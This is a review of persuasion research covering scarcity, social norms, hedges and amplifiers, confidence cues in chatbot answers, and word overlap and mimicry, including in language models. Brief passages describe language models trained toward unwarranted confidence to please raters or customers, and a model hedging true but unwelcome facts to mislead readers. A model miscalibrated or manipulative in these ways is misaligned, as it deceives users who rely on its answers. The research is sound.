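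Worchel and colleagues worried that students had guessed the experiment's purpose and played along, so they repeated four of the conditions with 66 women and questioned them closely afterwards. Among the 53 who had not guessed, the pattern reappeared, although not every difference was significant. The 13 who had guessed showed the opposite pattern and were least keen on the cookies when the supply had fallen. Thirteen people are too few to establish a reversal, but when they were included, the researchers found no effect of scarcity in the second experiment. This matters for persuasion outside the laboratory because a persuader can't exclude readers who see through the message.

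### How large the effect of scarcity is

Barton and colleagues report that a 1991 meta-analysis by Michael Lynn found an average correlation (r) of 0.12 between scarcity and the perceived value of a product. The effects varied far more across studies than chance would produce. One measure of this variation was 190, when it should have been about 48 if every study had the same true effect.

Barton and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 416 effects from 131 studies. Scarcity raised people's intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.37), which is an r of about 0.15. If half of all shoppers intended to buy, that would mean about 58 per cent with the scarcity cue and 42 per cent without it. The 0.31 is slightly high because Barton and colleagues adjusted the effects upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. Scarcity improved attitudes towards the product by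 only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for its perceived quality and 0.71 for its perceived popularity. Scarcity seems to convince people fairly easily that others want a product, without making them like it much more.

The effect on intentions also depended on the kind of scarcity and the kind of product:

| Product | High demand | Limited supply | Limited time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
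| All products | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Practical products | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Products bought for pleasure | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Experiences, such as concerts | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Products that matter a lot to the buyer | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Barton and colleagues suggest that people want to fit in when they buy something practical, such as washing powder, and to stand out when they buy a luxury. If so, a "limited edition" washing powder would have little appeal. This is plausible, but some of the figures come from ten or fewer effects, and the data fully supported only two of the twelve predictions about which kind of scarcity would work best where. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, found that scarcity caused by high demand makes a purchase more likely than scarcity caused by restricted supply, while Barton and colleagues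 found no significant difference overall between the three kinds of scarcity.

Scarcity had about half as much effect for familiar brands (0.21) as for unfamiliar ones (0.41), perhaps because people who know a brand need a cue less. The effect was close to zero in Germany (0.05) and large in Korea (0.70), though each of those averages is based on only eight effects.

Deadlines worked best for products that matter to the buyer. Barton and colleagues favour the explanation that buyers fear regretting a missed purchase, but lack of time to think could also explain this. The studies of deadlines combined them with sales promotions, so they don't show whether a deadline works without a discount. Only 24 of the 416 effects were based on what people actually did.

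It is unclear how much of this applies to texts that argue for an opinion, such as support for a tax reform, because they offer no product that could run out. The psychologist Timothy Brock proposed that information itself becomes more persuasive when few people have access to it, but Worchel and colleagues note that earlier studies of scarce messages had not supported this.

### What people do and what they approve of

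Psychologists divide social norms into descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. The two can differ, as when nearly everyone on a hospital ward thinks that staff should donate blood but few of them donate.

In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) tested descriptive norms on guests at an American hotel who did not know they were in a study. A card in each bathroom asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment, and some cards added that almost 75 per cent of guests did so. Among 433 stays, 44.1 per cent of guests reused a towel after the norm card and 35.1 per cent after the standard one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

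A second experiment, with 1,595 observations, compared the standard card with four norm cards, which referred to fellow guests, to citizens, to men and women, or to people who had stayed in the same room. The towel reuse rate was 44.5 per cent across the norm cards and 37.2 per cent with the standard card. It was highest with the same-room card, at 49.3 per cent. This is surprising because a separate group of 53 people rated being a guest in a particular room as the least important of these identities. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience to follow local habits, and do so even when, as here, those habits are no better a guide than other people's.

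The figure of 75 per cent came from the largest manufacturer of such cards and referred to guests who reused a towel at least once during their stay. The same-room card, which was the most effective, applied the figure to the past guests of each individual room. Apparently nobody had checked that claim, and Goldstein and colleagues themselves call the study cited on the card "ostensible".

### Failed replications and a disputed average

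Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, ran close copies of the experiment in two German hotels and got different results. In the first, with 724 observations, 81.9 per cent of guests reused a towel after a norm card and 83.7 per cent after the standard card. Norm cards about guests who had stayed in the same room did significantly worse than those about hotel guests in general. In the second hotel, with 204 observations, the standard card did better than the norm cards (93.3 against 76.5 per cent), although only 30 guests saw the standard card. Any card was better than none, since 64.3 per cent of guests reused a towel before the cards went up.

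Bohner and Schlüter also describe two earlier attempts. At an American resort, Schultz and colleagues found that a descriptive norm alone made no difference, even with nearly 400 observations per condition. Combining it with an injunctive norm did make a difference. At Alpine resorts, Reese and colleagues found that guests used fewer towels after seeing a card about guests who had stayed in the same room than after seeing one about hotel guests in general. However, the norm cards were no more effective overall than an environmental appeal.

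One explanation for the German results is that most guests there were already reusing their towels, which left little room for improvement. Another is that people who care about the environment focus on the environmental argument and ignore the cue, as the two-route models would predict. Bohner and Schlüter proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and their experiments tested neither.

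Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results*, combined seven towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect on their own. They reported a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = P(data | norm messages help) / P(data | norm messages make no difference)

Their result was 36.89. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the first at about 97 per cent.

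Carlsson and colleagues (2017), in *Bayes Factors From Pooled Data Are No Substitute for Bayesian Meta-Analysis*, objected that this method treats all the guests as if they were in one big study. The hotels differed in how many guests reused towels anyway and in what share saw a norm card, and pooling mixes up those differences with the effect of the cards. For example, the first two studies had effects of 0.381 and 0.305 (in log odds), which pooled to 0.340. Adding a third study with a smaller effect, 0.206, raised the pooled figure to 0.361, when a proper average would have fallen.

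When Carlsson and colleagues averaged the studies properly, assuming the true effect is the same everywhere, the Bayes factor fell to between 7 and 12. When they let the effect vary between studies, the Bayes factor could fall below 3, which they regard as inconclusive. The effect very probably does vary, given how different the American and German hotels were. In reply, Scheibehenne, Gronau and colleagues proposed averaging over both assumptions in *Fixed or Random*. The choice of studies is another weakness, because the seven came from fewer than half of the suitable papers, according to a later meta-analysis, *Promoting Sustainable Hotel Guest Behavior*.

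van der Linden and Chryst (2017), in *No Need for Bayes Factors*, estimated the size of the effect from the same data. About 50 per cent of guests reused towels without a norm message and 56 per cent with one, a gain of 6 points with a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 to 9.5. They pooled the guests too, so the interval is probably too narrow. A gain of 6 points is an r of about 0.06, roughly the advantage that stories have over other health messages. Norm messages probably do help a little on average, but a hotel manager could not count on it.

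### When the norm is unfavourable

Goldstein and colleagues limit their advice to cases where the true norm favours what the persuader wants. A hospital that reproaches its staff by saying "Only one in ten of you gives blood" also tells them that not giving is normal.

Cialdini and colleagues tested social proof in an Arizona national park where visitors were stealing petrified wood (*Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, 2006). They left marked pieces along the paths. Visitors stole about 8 per cent of the pieces where a sign tried to discourage theft by saying that many past visitors had taken wood, but under 2 per cent where a sign simply asked them not to take any.

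Telling readers the norm can also backfire with those who already do better than average. In a 2007 study, Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the notes for light users. The face is an injunctive norm, a sign that others approve of what the reader is doing.

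### True cues and false ones

When scarcity and social proof are true, a sensible reader should take them into account. Someone who knows that four places are left can decide whether to risk waiting. Popularity is evidence of quality as long as good things are popular more often than bad ones. Suppose that half the restaurants in a town are good, and that good ones are full on 80 per cent of evenings and poor ones on 40 per cent. For a visitor who finds a restaurant full,

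P(good | full) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

The crowd has raised the chance of a good meal from 50 to 67 per cent. But if a booking site shows "nearly full" beside every restaurant, the notice gives no information about any of them. The chance is still 50 per cent, though a visitor who trusts the site believes it is 67. A real crowd can also be misleading. If the first two diners chose the restaurant and the next fifty followed them in, the visitor is relying on the judgement of two people.

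False notices are common in online shops. Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, searched about 11,000 shopping websites for designs that pressure or deceive users. They found 393 countdown timers and showed that 157 were false, because the timer restarted when they reloaded the page or the offer continued after time ran out. They could show that only 17 of 632 low-stock notices were false, including some whose numbers were generated at random. The real number of false low-stock notices is probably higher, since outsiders can't inspect a shop's warehouse. They also found that 29 of 313 messages about what other shoppers were doing were false. The study did not measure whether any of these notices increased sales.

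Regulators have acted against misleading claims about scarcity and popularity. European Union law forbids traders to rush buyers by falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time. In 2019, six hotel booking sites promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority to stop giving a false impression of how popular a room was. One of the authority's concerns was that a site might mention other people looking at the same hotel without revealing that they wanted different dates, so even an accurate count could mislead. In 2024, the discount site Wowcher made commitments to the same authority about its countdown timers. In 2025, the European Commission and national consumer authorities told the fashion retailer Shein that several of its practices, including false purchase deadlines, broke EU law.

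### When readers recognize the tactic

A shopper who has watched a countdown restart may stop believing countdowns. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe this kind of learning in general terms. People judge a message using what they know about its topic, the persuader and persuasion itself, including which tactics persuaders use and why. Once readers recognize part of a message as a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, they take "Only two left" as information about the seller rather than the stock.

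People who recognize a persuasion tactic don't always resist it. A nurse may notice that the hospital mentions Friday's four remaining places to hurry her, and still think that fair, particularly if it is true. But noticing the tactic takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people who were busy with another task were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson of ulterior motives. A deadline that gives readers less time to weigh an offer may therefore also give them less time to recognize the deadline as a tactic.

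Barton and colleagues found no relation between the year of a study and the measured effect of scarcity on intentions to buy. If shoppers in general had learned to give scarcity less weight, the effect should have shrunk over the decades. However, most of those studies used hypothetical purchases, so the participants had little chance to find out that a seller had lied to them.

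## Do amplifiers and hedges change how persuasive a text is?

Amplifiers and hedges mostly change how strong or confident a claim sounds. On average, strong language seems to add almost nothing to persuasion, probably because readers already treat a plain statement as confident. Some hedges make a text much less persuasive, and others do no harm. The wording matters most when readers have little else to judge by, as when a language model answers a question they know nothing about.

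### One sentence in four styles

| Style | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | "The blood bank is short of donors." |
| With an amplifier | "The blood bank is extremely short of donors." |
| With a downtoner | "The blood bank is slightly short of donors." |
| With a hedge | "The blood bank seems to be short of donors." |

The downtoner makes the shortage sound smaller, while the hedge makes it less certain that there is a shortage at all, without changing its size. A downtoner needn't express doubt. A doctor, for example, can be sure that a patient is slightly anaemic. Advertising researchers call an amplifier that raises certainty, such as "definitely", a pledge.

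People also hedge for different reasons. "The vaccine may cause a mild fever" would be less accurate without the "may". "You might want to sit down" is polite. "It could be argued that the matron ignored the warnings" lets the writer make an accusation without taking responsibility for it. Pishwa's *Powerless language* similarly separates hedges that make a statement more accurate from those used strategically, as in political speech, and those that unintentionally make the speaker seem weak. A program that only counts words like "may" and "might" would treat all these hedges alike.

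### Why strong wording might help or backfire

Forceful language might persuade because it signals confidence, and confident people often know what they are talking about. Hedges might have the opposite effect. In research on "powerless" speech, the anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged and hesitated more than judges and expert witnesses. If listeners associate hedges with low status, hedging should make a speaker less persuasive.

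Researchers disagree about whether amplifiers such as "extremely" are a sign of strength or weakness. Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, list intensifiers, such as the doubled "very" in "it was very, very dark", alongside hedges among the markers of powerless language.

In 1985 the communication scholars Michael Burgoon and Gerald Miller proposed language expectancy theory, in which the effect of amplifiers and hedges depends on who is writing. Readers expect certain kinds of people to write in certain ways. A text that breaks these expectations should persuade more if readers like the surprise and less if they dislike it. An unpleasant surprise may even push them towards the opposite view. On this theory, a respected surgeon can call a hospital's hygiene "absolutely appalling", but a stranger who writes the same in an online review may just sound angry. The theory is hard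 to test fairly unless researchers measure expectations beforehand, because they might otherwise decide that a surprise was unpleasant only because the text failed to persuade.

A hedge could also help by making the writer seem honest. A car dealer who says a gearbox will "probably" last five years may be easier to believe than one who guarantees it.

### Strong language makes little difference on average

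In 1998 Mark Hamilton and John Hunter published a meta-analysis of language intensity, roughly how far the wording departs from neutral. O'Keefe and Hoeken re-analysed its 15 comparisons, which involved 3,864 people, and found an average r of 0.018 in favour of intense language (confidence interval −0.043 to 0.079). If half of all readers agreed with the message overall, about 51 per cent would agree after reading the intense version and 49 per cent after the milder one.

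The prediction interval is much wider, from −0.195 to 0.230, so in a new study the intense version could do better or worse by about 20 percentage points. This fits language expectancy theory, but also any other theory in which the effect depends on circumstances. Language intensity is also broader than amplification. Replacing "bad" with "disastrous" makes a text more intense without adding an amplifier, so the average is weak evidence about the word "extremely" in particular.

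Advertising experiments have tested something closer to the theory's prediction. In 1990 Goldberg and Hartwick found that claiming to rank first among the world's top 100 products worked better for a company with a high reputation, while claiming to rank twentieth worked better for one with a low reputation. But those claims state different facts. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) describes an experiment that changed only the markers of certainty. 137 Dutch adults read an advertisement for a nasal spray that would "always" or "in most cases" help them breathe freely, and was "absolutely" or "usually" the best choice for their nose. Some had read that the company was over 60 years old and held 48 per cent of the market, and others that it was 10 years old and held 4 per cent.

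The better-known company's advertisement was more persuasive, but choosing pledges or hedges made no significant difference for either company. Three earlier papers on advertising claims, two by Berney-Reddish and Areni and one by Hornikx and colleagues, had also found hedges and pledges equally persuasive. These results don't rule out a small effect. An experiment with 137 people can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The nasal spray experiment also had no version without a marker, so it can't show whether "always" and "in most cases" both increased persuasion or both reduced it.

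### Which hedges weaken a text

A 1998 meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper found that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion. But most studies of powerless language add several markers at once, including hesitations such as "uh", which rarely appear in writing. O'Keefe and Hoeken left the meta-analysis out of their review because it covered fewer than ten effects.

Studies of hedges alone have had conflicting results. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message with six different hedges was less persuasive than one with none. In *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, Hosman and Siltanen (2011) attributed the effects they found to argument quality and tag questions, such as "isn't it?", rather than to hedges.

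In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger argue that results conflict because researchers have treated all hedges as interchangeable. They expected a hedge's effect to depend on how likely it makes something sound ("probably" suggests a higher likelihood than "possibly") and on whether it commits the speaker personally (as "it seems to me" does, unlike "it seems"). In two experiments with 111 people each, participants chose which of two articles to read. Everyone saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, recommending the longer article, which would take more time for the same pay.

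| Experiment | Comment | Chose the recommended article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| First | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| First | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Second | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Second | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Second | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

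Recommendations hedged with "I believe" or "looks to me like" were about as persuasive as unhedged ones, while "I guess" made them much less persuasive. The difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was only marginally significant (p = .10), but a larger experiment with 400 people supported it. On a seven-point scale, products scored 4.86 when the recommendation began with a personal hedge such as "I'd argue" and 4.38 when it began with an impersonal one such as "arguably".

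Oba and Berger attribute both differences to how confident the speaker seems. In line with this, the choice of hedge mattered more when the speaker was a trusted expert. When a trusted mechanic said that a used car was "almost certainly" in good shape, people rated it 4.88, compared with 4.53 when the mechanic said "it feels like" the car was. When the speaker knew little about cars, the ratings were 3.64 and 3.68, respectively.

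It is often reasonable to respond to these hedges. Someone who says "I guess" is telling the listener that they aren't sure, so their recommendation should get less weight. The effects are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary persuasive text, because participants were given a single sentence of praise with no reasons. *The Persuasive Impact of Different Types of Hedges* (Oba, Berger and Boghrati, 2024) has since added an analysis of online reviews to the laboratory work.

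The position of a hedge may matter too. "Last winter the ward may have run short of blood" casts doubt on the evidence, while "so we will probably need more donors" only reflects the uncertainty of the future. Durik and colleagues studied the position of hedges in 2008, but their hedged text used "probably" and "possibly" together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a hedge's position from that of its strength.

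Studies of existing arguments give a less clear picture than experiments. Successful arguments on Reddit contain more hedges than unsuccessful ones. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) found that the effect of hedging differs between objective and subjective measures of an argument's quality.

### Expressed certainty in a language model's answers

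Language models can express any degree of certainty in an answer, and users often can't check the answer without looking elsewhere. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time after both confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time. Amplifiers therefore increased reliance very little, if at all, compared with plain statements, as the research on persuasive messages would suggest.

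The wording has less influence when people can read the whole answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Most participants also saw a cue of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 with a low-confidence one, a difference of only about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But the cues were arbitrary, and they affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct (3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones).

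When Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right, trust fell more on average among people who had seen a high-confidence cue than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Outside an experiment, many readers never learn whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

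Hedges can protect readers from a language model's mistakes. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person, people relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves. This need not contradict Oba and Berger's finding that personal hedges are more persuasive, because "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about a claim that "I believe" would endorse.

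Other signs of uncertainty work less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual uncertain words in an answer made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Marking the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers.

### When confident wording comes apart from accuracy

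A speaker is calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80 per cent of the things they call 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and says "certainly" with 90 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Then

P(right | "certainly") = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.91

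A reader who acts on the "certainly" answers and checks the others will act on 6 wrong answers in every 100 questions. If someone tunes the model to say "certainly" every time, because confident answers please customers, its answers will be as accurate as before, but the same reader will act on 30 wrong answers in every 100.

Zhou and colleagues tested a milder version of this. Participants played 50 rounds of the capitals game, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the system's confidence always matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. In another group, the system gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76 per cent of the time in those rounds and 86 per cent in the later ones, even though the system's confidence matched its accuracy again by then. In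 a third group, the system hedged five right answers. Participants chose correctly 66 per cent of the time at first, but recovered to 98 per cent. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth as likely spammers, which may have hidden some of the harm.

The third group also shows that a persuader could misuse hedges. A model could lead readers to disregard true but unwelcome facts by hedging them, without stating anything false.

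Language models can learn to avoid hedging without anyone intending it. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second model that scores replies according to what human raters prefer. Zhou and colleagues used one such model to score various openings to an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters in the underlying data also tended to choose replies without hedges. Training on such scores discourages hedging even when an answer is likely to be wrong. Among the confidently worded answers from the 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, only 53 per cent were correct.

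Those figures are out of date, but the problem persists in newer models. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a later comparison in which both people and four language models overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting American football results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns developers against presenting a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless they have checked it for the task.

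Readers can't easily correct for bad calibration by judging the content themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had short conversations with an AI assistant about questions they had already answered. Where they had been unsure, their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, and they adopted the assistant's false answers at least as often as its true ones. The experiment tested whole conversations, so we can't tell how much the assistant's confident wording contributed.

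Developers can also make a model's wording match its accuracy more closely. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability models assign to an answer with readers' confidence in that answer. According to UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but explanations that conveyed the model's uncertainty helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

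## Does sharing words with the reader make a text more persuasive?

Sharing words with the reader probably does little by itself to make a text persuasive, though the evidence is mixed. Waitresses who repeated their customers' orders earned larger tips, but on an internet debating forum, the replies that changed people's minds took less of their vocabulary from the reader's post than similar replies that failed. Repeating words between the sentences of a text, which is another kind of lexical overlap, makes the text easier to follow.

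### Repetition within a text

Duerr and Gloor cite *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) for their definition of lexical overlap. In that paper's model, readers turn a text into propositions, each made up of a relation and the things it relates. "The ward needs blood" becomes (NEED, WARD, BLOOD), and "Blood keeps for six weeks" becomes (KEEP, BLOOD, SIX WEEKS). The reader can connect the two sentences at once because both mention blood.

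Readers can hold only a few propositions in mind, so they work through a text in chunks. If a new chunk shares nothing with what they still have in mind, they search back through the text. If that fails, they have to infer the missing link. Someone who reads "The ward needs blood. Friday's clinic has four free places" must work out that the clinic collects blood. Kintsch and van Dijk assume that these searches and inferences take effort and make a text harder to understand.

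The overlap in this model is between concepts, not words. "The ward needs blood. It ran out on Monday" is easy to follow, although the two sentences have no word in common. A program that counts repeated words therefore measures this overlap only roughly. Coh-Metrix is a program that computes more than 200 measures of a text. Georgia State University's *What is the Coh-Metrix?* describes one group of these as measuring words and ideas that overlap across sentences. Overlap measures may count only repeated nouns, or also words with the same stem, such as "donor" and "donate".

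Kintsch and van Dijk wanted to predict what readers remember from a text and how they summarize it, not whether they agree with it. According to the two-route models, more readers can weigh a text's arguments when it is easier to follow, which should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

Duerr and Gloor also claim that overlap meets the reader's expectations about language. For this they cite Fritz Heider's 1958 book on balance theory, which concerns people's attitudes to each other and to some object. A leaflet can repeat its own terms throughout without using any words its reader would have chosen.

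### Counting the words a text shares with its reader

The Jaccard measure is a simple way to compare the vocabulary of two texts:

Jaccard overlap = number of shared words / number of distinct words in both texts together

Suppose someone complains that a car tax hurts rural families, and someone else replies that rural families need a car. Without the small grammatical words, the complaint is {car, tax, hurts, rural, families} and the reply is {rural, families, need, car}. They share three of six distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5.

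Other measures divide by the length of only one text, or don't divide at all. They can disagree when a reply gets longer, as happens here if the writer adds six new words that aren't in the complaint:

| Measure | Original reply | Reply with six new words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of shared words | 3 | 3 |
| Shared words as a fraction of the complaint | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shared words as a fraction of the reply | 0.75 | 0.30 |
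| Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Researchers also need to count content words separately from function words. Content words, mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, carry the subject matter. Function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, hold the sentence together. Take the post "The tax is bad for the families" and two possible replies:

| Reply | Jaccard overlap, all words | Function words | Content words |
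| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The money is good for the roads" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Some families escape this bad tax" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |

The two replies get the same overall score, even though the reply about roads copies only the post's phrasing and the reply about families copies only its subject matter. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) describes the distinction between phrasing and subject matter as the difference between how people communicate and what they communicate.

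People choose function words with little thought, so psychologists treat them as a sign of style (and sometimes of personality). A common measure of style matching compares how often two people use a class of function words:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the percentages of each person's words that belong to the class. If articles make up 8 per cent of a reader's words and 6 per cent of the writer's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Researchers often average the scores for nine such classes. Two texts can match closely on this measure even if they are on different subjects.

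### Winning and losing replies on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta and explain why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 20,000 of these discussions, from January 2013 to August 2015, in *Winning Arguments*. Other researchers later ran a covert experiment on the forum with AI-written comments.

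Tan and colleagues paired each winning reply with the losing reply to the same post that had the most similar vocabulary, measured by Jaccard overlap excluding function words. Both replies in a pair addressed the same person and often made similar points. They excluded opening replies of fewer than 50 words and kept only discussions with at least ten challengers and several failed attempts that the poster had probably seen. This gave them 3,456 pairs to analyse and another 807, from the last few months of the data, for testing predictions. They compared both the opening replies and everything each challenger wrote in the exchange.

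Winning replies tended to be longer, which distorts most word counts. As a check, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

| Feature | Replies at full length | Opening replies cut to equal length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the post in content words, relative to length | Lower in winning replies | Lower in winning replies |
| Overlap with the post in function words, relative to length | Higher in winning replies | Lower in winning replies |
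| Number of hedges | Higher in winning replies | No significant difference |

Only the result for content words held up. The hedge result is weak evidence because hedges per word did not differ significantly, and a longer reply has room for more hedges. The result for phrases such as "for example" is weak for the same reason. Winning replies contained more links, in total and per word, and used calmer language.

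In one pair, the poster had argued that people should drive at any speed they like as long as they aren't reckless. The losing commenter repeated the poster's word, asking who decides what is "reckless." The winning commenter described, without using that word, how a driver doing 65 miles an hour barely has time to react to a car doing 40.

Tan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to pick the winner of each pair, where guessing would be right half the time. Measures of overlap between the opening reply and the post were the most informative set of features they tried. Using only these, the model picked correctly in 65.1 per cent of the 807 test pairs, compared with 59.6 per cent using the individual words in the replies and about 60 per cent using only their length. When the replies were equally long, overlap still predicted the winner about 64 per cent of the time.

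### Why low overlap may not be the cause

Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused people to change their minds. Someone who raises a fact that the poster has missed will need words that aren't in the post, and the fact may persuade the poster, not the new words. If so, replacing "car" with "automobile" throughout a reply would lower the overlap without making the reply more persuasive. The posters had also asked for counter-arguments, so they may have been more interested in new information than most readers are.

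Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with Duerr and Gloor's claim that overlap persuades. They cite the study as evidence about hedges but don't mention that its best predictor of success was *dissimilar* wording.

Other correlations are mixed. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) describes one study in which better counselling sessions had more style matching and another in which they had less. The first study looked at face-to-face sessions and the second at text messages. *Mimicry Is Presidential* (2015) links style matching in American presidential debates to better poll results for the candidate who did the matching. But the candidate wasn't matching the viewers' style, so this can't show that people are persuaded by hearing their own words.

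### Experiments on repeating people's words

The idea that copying makes people like each other draws on research into gestures. In *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999), participants described photographs with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. When the partner copied their posture and movements, participants liked the partner more and thought the interaction went more smoothly.

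van Baaren (2003), in *Mimicry for money*, tested something similar with words. A waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word, and those customers left larger tips. Time puts the gain at 70 per cent. In a second experiment, repeating the order also raised tips above their level before the study began.

Customers may have been rewarding the waitress for getting their order right. In a follow-up study by van Baaren, repeating the order earned larger tips than paraphrasing it or writing it down in front of the customer, which also show that the server has understood. This suggests that the exact words mattered. However, a waitress knows which customers she is copying and may treat them more warmly in other ways. Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021), in *Does it pay to imitate?*, point out that the 2003 paper reports no check on this, and that a waitress who doesn't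 repeat the order may seem curt.

Other field experiments have changed even more things at once. In *Mimicry and law*, a lawyer repeated and paraphrased some clients' statements and adopted their tone of voice, but gave other clients replies such as "okay". Any advantage of the first approach could come from the lawyer sounding attentive rather than from shared words.

Lelonkiewicz and colleagues better isolated the effect of word choice. In two preregistered online experiments, with 155 and 147 people, participants took turns naming pictures with a partner who was really a computer program. If a participant typed "eraser", the program later called the same picture either "eraser" or "rubber". On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated a partner who copied their words at 5.60 and one who did not at 5.57. In the second experiment, where the participant and the program introduced themselves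 first, the ratings were 6.10 and 6.03. Copying made no significant difference to how people rated the interaction or to how much money they put into a shared pool.

These experiments could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the average effects of stories, moral reminders or scarcity. Participants also named pictures alone at a computer, which may not have felt social. But earlier results were also inconsistent. In one set of experiments that Lelonkiewicz and colleagues describe, copying a partner's sentence structure made the partner like the copier less the first time and had no reliable effect the second time. A review by Hale and Hamilton (2016) concludes that the effects of mimicry on liking are fragile and vary with the context and the person.

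### Language models that echo their users

Language models often reuse their users' words even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The models often matched the other speaker's wording more closely than the original human lines did. Models trained to follow instructions generally did this less, although they repeated more names.

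Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT and measured how far one side's use of a word makes the other side more likely to use it:

convergence = P(reply contains the word, given that the message did) − P(reply contains the word)

For common nouns, convergence was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. People talking to other people scored about 0.10 to 0.13. For function words, the scores were only 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for users. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins studied. Part of the gap for nouns probably arises because an answer to a question about cars has to mention cars, and because ChatGPT's long answers have more room for repetition. The conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

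Blevins did not measure whether this echoing affects users' opinions. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) came closer with a preregistered experiment in which 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style. For the others, a program analysed the function words in the user's recent messages before each reply and selected a tone for the chatbot to adopt.

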